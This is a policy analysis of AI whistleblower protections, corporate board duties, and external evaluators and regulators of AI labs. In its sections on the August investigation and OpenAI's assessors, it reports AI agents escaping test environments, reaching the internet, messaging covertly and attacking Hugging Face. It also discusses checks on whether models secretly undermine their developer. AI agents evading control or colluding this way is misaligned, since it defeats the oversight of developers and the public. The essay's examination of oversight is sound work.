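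After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing shareholders sued the company's directors, alleging that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular way of hearing about it. A judge let the main claim proceed in 2021, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, paid by their insurers, without admitting wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with safety expertise and an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns. More than two years after the settlement, an expert panel reported lingering fear of retaliation at Boeing.

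Marchand requires directors to try to monitor risks, so directors of an AI company who never asked about loss of control would be in a poor position. Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety committees, and a committee that meets and keeps minutes is a good defence, even if managers tell it little. A board that hears a warning, discusses it and makes a bad decision will usually be safe from liability.

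Courts have also been reluctant to apply this duty to every danger. In 2020 hackers used SolarWinds software to break into government agencies and other customers, and shareholders sued the company's directors. A Delaware judge dismissed the suit in 2022, partly because the company had not broken any law on cybersecurity. A suit over an AI accident could fail for a similar reason, because American law has few binding rules on how developers must train and test their models. California has since required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, which would give shareholders slightly stronger grounds to sue.

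Only shareholders can bring these suits, and any damages go to the company. People harmed by an accident would have to sue in some other way. Public benefit status gives them little help, because in Delaware only shareholders can enforce the duty to weigh the public benefit, and in a listed company they need to own the lesser of 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. A controlling owner may also be able to reincorporate the company in a state with more favorable law. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Texas now lets listed companies bar such suits by anyone with less than 3% of the shares.

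The duty may be most useful before any lawsuit. If shareholders sue, their lawyers will look for documents such as an engineer's written warning to the board, so a careful director will want to be able to show what she did about it. This works only if engineers know they can write to the board and their managers let the letters through.

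## What whistleblower law protects

In the United States, the legal options of an engineer fired for warning her board about a danger depend largely on whether the danger is also illegal. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but much of what worries AI safety researchers is legal. A company that releases a model its own staff consider unsafe may not have broken any law. The people who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter gave this gap in protection as one reason for writing it.

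Some workers have wider protection. According to an investigation by the San Francisco Public Press, federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect employees and contractors who report a hazard, whether or not it breaks a law. Federal civil servants who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety have had similar protection for decades. But the civil servants' law doesn't apply to private companies, as *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out. An AI safety researcher would therefore have more protection at a government agency than at an AI company. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps AI whistleblowers find lawyers and money, so he is not neutral on this subject.

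### Securities law

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud or breaches of SEC rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that this may help staff at companies with AI products. Anthropic's employees should have gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026.

Suppose a listed company told investors that its models could not escape their test environments, and an engineer knew that one had escaped. She could report that the company was misleading investors, and the Act would probably protect her. If the company had admitted the danger in its prospectus, she would have much less to report, however serious the danger was. Securities law mainly governs whether a company misleads investors about a risk, not whether it should take the risk.

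The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report securities violations to the SEC, even if the company, like OpenAI, has not listed its shares. SEC Rule 21F-17 also forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible violation. In a policy analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain that the SEC can enforce this rule without showing that an agreement actually silenced anyone, which makes the rule well suited to contracts like OpenAI's old exit agreements. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements under the rule.

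Whistleblower protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act can depend heavily on who counts as an employee. Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who wrote the Act's whistleblower provision, complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the protection to subsidiaries' employees in 2010. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Act also protected employees of a listed company's contractors.

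### California's SB 53

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees in any industry who report a suspected breach of the law to the government or to a superior. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, widened protection at companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

First, SB 53 turned some safety promises into legal duties. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal commentary that Koch probably co-wrote, notes that any employee can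 now report a breach of these duties and claim protection under the general law.

Each company writes its own framework, which can limit what employees can report. If a company has promised to stop testing after a model escapes, an engineer can report that it carried on, but she may have no breach to report if it promised only that it "may consider" stopping. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

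Second, SB 53 protects some employees who report a danger that breaks no law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

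These conditions have odd results. An engineer can use this provision to report a 5% chance that a model will escape and kill 1,000 people in one accident, if a court agrees that 5% is a material risk. But the provision doesn't cover an engineer who is certain that a model will kill 500 people one at a time, because no single incident is large enough. LawAI notes that it also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs, however large.

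#### The September amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The Public Press found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 excluded most of these people, after the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, negotiated with the industry. The final version gives the new protection only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers, called the narrowing "concerning". Contractors often outnumber employees at AI companies, and some of them test models for dangerous behaviour.

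LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, and perhaps everyone who works on information security. But courts may have to decide who is covered, so an engineer on the edge of the definition may not know whether she is protected until after she has spoken up.

The provision on catastrophic risk covers harm that hasn't happened yet, so the Public Press goes too far when it also lists warnings given before any harm has occurred as unprotected. But the provision's critics are right that its threshold is hard to meet. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a flaw would cause. Wiener called the protection of warnings about lawful practices a bold new step, although aviation and railway workers already had it.

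#### Whom an employee can tell, and what she can recover

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

Under SB 53, large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. This should make it harder for managers to keep a warning from the board. But LawAI thinks companies will probably be able to work out who wrote a report, and notes that the law does not explicitly forbid them from trying.

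If a company fires a whistleblower, she has to show that her report was a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can grant temporary relief while the case continues, such as ordering the company to keep her on. In deciding whether to do so, the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues.

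Her right to damages is less clear, because the new section provides for legal fees and injunctions but does not specify which damages she can claim. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's advice to employers, takes the view that employees can claim damages. Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) calls the remedies ambiguous. The state can also fine the company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, about what a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every ten minutes.

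### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the danger is to only one person. When New York passed the RAISE Act, its law on advanced AI, in 2025, legislators relied on the general law to protect whistleblowers instead of copying California's narrower version. Illinois has protected employees who report such dangers in good faith since January 2025. The New York and Illinois protections mainly help people who work in those states, while most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California.

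The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Like section 1102.5, the directive protects reports of breaches, but the AI Act makes some dangerous conduct a breach. It requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public, so a company that ignores a serious danger may already be breaking the law. A legislature can therefore protect more warnings by widening whistleblower law or by making more dangerous conduct illegal.

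The directive also covers contractors, suppliers' staff, colleagues and relatives. LawAI thinks covering relatives matters in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI. Someone can go public if they have reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent. If the employer then punishes them, it has to prove that it did so for another reason. But member states enforce the directive through their own laws, so a researcher fired by an American company in San Francisco would find it difficult to use.

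### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley and five other senators, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, introduced a federal bill in May 2025. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and contractors of almost any employer. It would protect two kinds of report:

- An AI security vulnerability, meaning a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology.
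- An AI violation, meaning either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

Whistleblowers could go to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to act. Those who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Successful claimants would get their jobs back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that included legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force a whistleblower into private arbitration.

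The bill has no threshold of 50 deaths, so it would protect many warnings that SB 53 does not. Gitau and colleagues support it but criticise the words "appropriately respond", which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains. An employer could point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the whistleblower had no protection. The bill would protect reports of conduct that a whistleblower "reasonably believes" is a violation, so she would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. But she might still lose if the company had examined her warning before rejecting it. The wording also fits badly with a first report to a manager, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond.

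Back pay could also leave out much of what AI staff earn. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put engineers' median pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. If an engineer at the median spent a year out of work, double back pay would come to about $1.1 million with equity and between $480,000 and $620,000 without it. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly. They also want protection for people on work visas, who could lose the right to stay in the country along with the job, and for anyone who reports a breach of a state's AI law.

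#### Where the bill stands

*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups, including the advocacy group National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee that has to consider the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical provisions as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A single senator can block a bill under that procedure, and Grassley's bill was still pending in early November.

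*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress was still negotiating the year-end defence bill at the start of December. If the whistleblower provisions do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the whistleblower bill will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. The bill could still pass, since three of its six original sponsors are Democrats, but Grassley will no longer be in the majority.

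### Secrets, leaks and opportunists

The companies' main objection to these laws is that they could expose trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that companies had pressed Wiener's team on this. He also thought that protecting too many people would greatly increase the number who took unfair advantage. Encode's lawyer received a subpoena from OpenAI, so companies are not the only ones who worry about abuse of these protections.

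The drafters' main answer was to limit whom people can tell. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects someone who goes to the press. California's public records law does not apply to covered employees' reports, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing reports on. As a result, nobody can request these reports the way Edward Hammond requested documents from Texas A&M. The public will get only an anonymised annual summary from the attorney general, starting in January 2027.

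Federal law gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do it to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reveals one to warn about a danger that breaks no law doesn't get that immunity.

A leak could also harm the public directly, for example if it helped someone steal a model or bypass its safeguards. The federal bill would protect only "lawful" acts, so an employee who stole files could not rely on it. It would also encourage people to report weak security, which should help prevent thefts. The objection is stronger against a change that Gitau and colleagues want. They would protect people who go public when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent. They would exclude classified information, but the details of the pathogen that David Relman asked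 a newspaper not to name may not be classified, and publishing them could still be dangerous.

Opportunistic reporting is the hardest problem to rule out. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could report a danger first, which would force the company to defend the dismissal. To limit this, the drafters require that she reasonably believe what she reports, and SB 53 lets the company discipline her for unrelated conduct even while a court order protects her. The federal bill offers no reward for reporting, and even the larger rewards under the False Claims Act did not seem to attract weaker claims.

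A company that punishes someone for good reasons could still lose in court if it kept poor records. That risk would grow under Gitau and colleagues' proposal that courts presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, as California already does for some claims. Companies could protect themselves by recording performance problems when they arise.

### A researcher who talks to an evaluator

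Suppose a researcher at a large AI company in San Francisco studies whether models can break out of their test environments. She finds logs showing that some agents have reached the open internet. She describes the logs to a scientist at an independent nonprofit that evaluates the company's models, and three weeks later the company fires her for sharing confidential information. This hypothetical case resembles part of the account given by the researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026.

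| Condition | SB 53 | Federal bill, if it became law |
|---|---|---|
| Her employer | Covered if it has trained a model above the computing threshold | Covered, like almost any employer |
| Her job | Covered, because she assesses the risk of incidents; a contractor would not be | Covered; so would a contractor or former employee |
| The danger | She must reasonably believe that it could cause a catastrophe, or that the company has broken SB 53 | She must reasonably believe that it is substantial and specific, and that the company has not responded appropriately |
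| The person she told | Not a permitted recipient | Not a permitted recipient |
| Her remedy | None for this conversation | None for this conversation |

She might meet the first three conditions under both texts. Danger would be the difficult condition under SB 53, because agents that reach the internet have evaded control but may not threaten 50 people. Her case would be easier if the company's published framework promised isolated testing, because the company would then have broken a legal duty. But neither text protects what she told the evaluator, so meeting these conditions would not help her.

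Her position would be better if she had told her manager first. SB 53 would protect that report if she met the other conditions, and she could argue that the report contributed to her dismissal. The company would reply that it fired her for talking to the evaluator. To win, it would have to show that it would have fired her for that alone. The best evidence, such as how it treated colleagues who did the same, would be in its own records, and she would probably need a lawsuit to get them.

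She might also have a claim if the company fired her because it feared she would go to the attorney general next. Section 1102.5 forbids an employer to punish an employee because it believes she may report a violation of the law to the government. But she would struggle to prove her managers' motive without a revealing email.

The scientist has even less protection. Suppose he takes her account to the attorney general, and the company responds by ending the nonprofit's access to its models. SB 53 protects only the developer's own employees, and the federal bill would protect people who work directly for the company, but he works for the nonprofit. The European Union's directive can also protect the organisation that employs a whistleblower, so a nonprofit that lost a contract in this way might have a claim there.

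Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement with its developer. That would protect the scientist but not the researcher, because it would not change whom people can tell. Their proposal on public disclosure, which covers disclosure to the research community, could protect the researcher if she had first reported the danger through official channels and the company had not responded adequately within a reasonable time.

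Legislators could protect her more simply by adding evaluators who have a written agreement with the developer to the list of people she can tell. These evaluators have usually promised to keep the company's secrets, so the trade-secret objection would be much weaker for them than for journalists.

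## Outside assessors, regulators and courts

Telling an outside evaluator about a danger helps only if the evaluator can do something about it. That depends on who chose the evaluator, what the company lets them see, who decides what they may publish, and whether anyone can order the company to stop. The overseer at the Millstone nuclear plant reported to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could keep the reactors shut. No law gives an outside assessor at an American AI company the backing of a regulator with similar power.

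AI companies have mostly given outside assessors access by private agreement. METR used to insist that it had not audited anyone. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots under confidentiality agreements and provided no meaningful oversight. Arrangements in 2026 go much further.

### The August investigation

On 29 July 2026, just over two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders examine what its agents had done. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of their access as well as their findings, so readers can judge both.

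The outside team agreed seven questions with OpenAI. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and any concealment or collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The team could not look into whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well it had investigated, whether its fixes would work, or how training had produced the behaviour. It could therefore explain what the agents did, but not whether anyone at OpenAI had dismissed a warning, a question central to California's lawsuit.

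Some of what the team published bears on that question anyway. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal software store, and OpenAI paused some of its tests while it investigated. It replaced the store and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day agents were using the new store to exchange messages again. OpenAI had responded to a sign of trouble, but not sufficiently.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They started with about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of a break-in. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They then took 100 of the agents' messages at random, looked for the sender of each in their records, and concluded that the agents in those records produced well over 95% of the activity on the message board. Because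 many of the records had gaps, they thought they held a little over 90% of that activity. Investigators who can run a check like this don't have to take the company's word that it has handed over everything.

The team also couldn't question the internal model that ran about 95% of the attacking agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, analyse most of it. Copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. The team noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but couldn't rule them out.

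OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general account of its terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. It also commented on tone and emphasis, and the team made changes in response. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

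In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 of free computing for the analysis, so money was probably not the main pressure. But an assessor who needs the company's permission to come back has a reason to soften criticism, as does an employee who needs her salary.

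The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation should trace the behaviour back to particular training runs and assess whether the planned fixes address the cause. This could take weeks or months. METR also sees value in narrower investigations, like the August one, that establish basic facts quickly.

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and asked that investigators get the access the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has after an accident. The NTSB decides for itself what to investigate, can demand records and publishes its own findings. It can't ground aircraft, though the Federal Aviation Administration can. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting investigators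 when no law required it, and for inviting them back when they complained. But a company whose leaders didn't want to learn about problems could have invited nobody.

### The September pledges

Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September to admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors working inside a company with access to its models, records and staff. Dario Amodei wanted them to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

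The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with decided what to publish. It did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

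The companies reasonably worried that an evaluator who learned one company's methods might later work for a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. But a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. The researchers OpenAI fired in October were worried about model designs that hide more of a model's reasoning, and companies guard few things more closely than the design of their models.

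### What Anthropic has delivered

By 15 October, six METR employees had Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in a few defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

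Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access after that review. New evaluators have to earn the company's trust before they can criticise it freely, which is understandable if the company fears leaks, but awkward because the company is the one being examined.

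The company also set conditions for evaluators' independence, such as not owning its shares or taking its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR can afford to forgo that funding because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors in the largest banks. The access is comparable, but a bank doesn't choose its examiners, and the agencies that send them can order it to stop an unsafe practice, whereas METR can only publish. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", though he would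 still rather have them than not. The six will have to choose what to read, so outsiders should treat a clean report as covering only what the researchers had time to examine.

It is too early to say what embedding adds. METR lists reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November, but it had also reviewed one part of the February report before embedding staff at the company. Its more limited exercises have already found problems. In March Anthropic let one METR employee spend three weeks attacking the systems it relies on to monitor its agents, and the employee found several new weaknesses. In October METR and Redwood reported that OpenAI had let them do the same, also over three weeks and with a similar result, although Hindustan Times notes that OpenAI redacted some of the findings.

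### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November cover four organisations with different jobs. Only two of the jobs come close to a general check on how safe its models are:

- Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, has six people there for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether it would notice.
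- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A broader test of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement.
- Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests over about six weeks. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so it is closer to a contractor than an inspector.

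The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models is a large gap, since an internal model did most of the damage in July. thezvi points out another gap, that none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. They also can't read the company's internal chat, as an employee could.

#### Redaction and attestation

Apollo's terms are the best documented. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo gets relevant code, data and training results, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information that is a trade secret, poses a security risk or is technically infeasible to share. It can also ask Apollo to redact confidential material from Apollo's two public reports, even if that material is evidence for a conclusion. OpenAI has promised not to withhold or redact anything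 merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions weaken its case.

Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. It can't publish what they say unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that.

Some of these terms are fair to both sides, since an employee might be mistaken and a company should have a chance to correct the record. But if an engineer had reported in June that agents were escaping and her manager had told her to carry on, she could tell Apollo only with OpenAI's authorisation, and formal conversations go on the record, according to Infobae. If the files Apollo can see contained no record of her report, OpenAI would have to confirm her story before the public could read it. The terms work well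 for technical findings, which Apollo can reproduce, but badly for evidence that managers ignored a warning.

In October METR had proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff. Such interviews would help an outside assessor more than any improvement in access to models. Staff would also need clear protection from punishment, because OpenAI had just fired three researchers, partly over their contact with outsiders.

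#### The December dispute

On 4 December TechCrunch reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had publicly complained about the scope of Apollo's assessment. He said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access on offer, and that it was only a starting point. According to Infobae, Chen said the evaluators had access to the largest training run in the company's history, along with its transcripts, its monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke was trying to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

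Both men could be right about the facts, because the largest reinforcement-learning run is still one part of one model's training. One of the four claims Apollo has to assess is that OpenAI's models have not tried to undermine the company during internal use, and access to a training run isn't enough to settle that. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

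Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that something in a company's training has taught its models to work against the company, and that the fault is equally likely to be in any of five places. An assessor inspects one of them, using a method certain to find any fault there, and finds nothing. The chance of a fault falls only to about 17%. If the place inspected was as likely to contain the fault as the other four together, the chance falls to 11%. Chen's point about the size of the run therefore has some merit, but even then more than half of the original 20% chance would remain after a clean report.

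Neither side has named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell what the limits are. N1's *AI istraživači tvrde da im OpenAI ograničava provjeru sigurnosti njegovih modela* adds that outside experts doubted evaluators could reach a credible judgement without full access to the training process. Meinke was at least free to complain, and OpenAI had to answer him in public. This pressure works better on a company that cares about its reputation for safety than on one whose leaders would be happy to see the assessors go.

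### Checks that a company cannot decline

Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. A company legally required to have audits can't end them by letting a contract lapse, and its assessors need not worry that a harsh report will stop audits altogether. They may still worry about losing the client if the company chooses and pays them. Listed companies must hire financial auditors, but those auditors exposed only 14% of the frauds in the study by Dyck and colleagues. So an audit duty needs rules on who picks the auditor, what the auditor can demand to see and who receives the report.

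The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. It can call on a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses, or that blocks an evaluation, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. Companies can challenge these fines before the EU's Court of Justice.

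| Check | Who chooses the assessor | What the assessor can see | Who controls publication | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | Data that OpenAI supplied on seven agreed questions | OpenAI could redact anything non-public | OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what its risk staff see, except customer data, legal advice and model design | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Anthropic |
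| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods | Apollo, subject to redaction and attestation | OpenAI |
| European Commission | The Commission | Documents, the model and its source code | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets | The Commission, for models on the EU market |

The European powers have limits as well. The AI Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts much of the earlier research and testing. OpenAI told the August investigators that the internal model behind most of the July attack was a research model that it did not intend for production. The Commission therefore probably could not have stopped the tests. The powers are also new, and regulators may hesitate to use the powers they have, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse.

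Courts can act against a company that refuses all cooperation, and they can force it to produce documents that no embedded evaluator would see. But they are slow, and someone has to bring a case. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack. By then, according to Greg Brockman in TheWrap, OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. OpenAI disputes the allegations. A judge could still order lasting changes, but they would come too late to help Hugging Face.

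### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on what they called superintelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls and independent assessments. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord also lacks clear instructions on how assessors should do their work, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of a Reuters report. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for fully independent assessments, broad access to models and protection for assessors from retaliation. Without such rules, a company can meet its commitment by choosing an assessor it likes, limiting the assessment to a narrow question and making many redactions.

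The accord has had some effect. OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors, but thezvi noticed that the company did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge of employee-like access. A weak common standard can give a company an easier commitment to meet than its own promise. However, the accord also covers Meta and xAI, whose leaders had made no such pledge, and even a vague commitment gives critics something to quote.

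### Who could order a stop

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to give a federal official power over AI models like the NRC's power over reactors. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026 and which has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would require independent audits and let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because it covers internal use, it could apply to a test like the one in July. A bill planned by Democrat Ted Lieu would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a system shut down, but only once harm from certain catastrophic incidents had begun.

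#### The draft attributed to Anthropic

Another proposal became public through a leak. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says Anthropic had been quietly circulating a draft federal bill that would make it very hard to stop a dangerous AI project. By his account, a stop order would work like this:

1. The Commerce Secretary would personally approve a detailed case and take it to one federal court in Washington.
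2. The government would have to show an imminent risk and explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe.
3. It would also have to prove that no milder measure would work.
4. The judge would decide from scratch, without deferring to the government's expertise.
5. The order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

Under the draft, a one-year halt would take nine successful applications. If the government had a 90% chance of winning each one, independently of the others, it would win all nine about 39% of the time. Millstone's reactors stayed shut for more than two years, which would have taken at least 17 orders. The NRC could keep them shut that long because the owner had to show that the plant was fit to restart. The draft would put the burden of proof on whoever wants a halt, as Thiokol's managers did on the night before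 the Challenger launch.

Requiring an imminent risk is also a problem because evidence about a new technology may never be specific enough to show one. Wiblin thinks it is unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would qualify. He calls the requirement a strange proposal from a company whose chief executive puts the chance of AI going very badly at 25%.

The draft would also stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo independent evaluation. This would cancel most of the AI safety laws of California, Illinois and New York. One clause mentions the states' power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but in the leaked text that clause isn't connected to the part that overrides state law. Wiblin suspects that the drafters meant to remove that power too.

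A good argument for a high bar is that an official who can close an AI company on thin evidence can also threaten to close it for political reasons, and Anthropic has had bitter disputes with the Trump administration. Wiblin accepts this, but argues that a company worried about a hostile president should want the states to keep their powers, or at least let state attorneys general apply to the same court.

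Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence of the draft. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and blamed poor communication. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the section on state laws so that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, which shut a system down. By Wiblin's account, it has not offered to let states themselves halt the training or release of systems. Only the Commerce Secretary could ask the court for a stop order, so there might be no request if the Secretary shared a company's low opinion of its critics.
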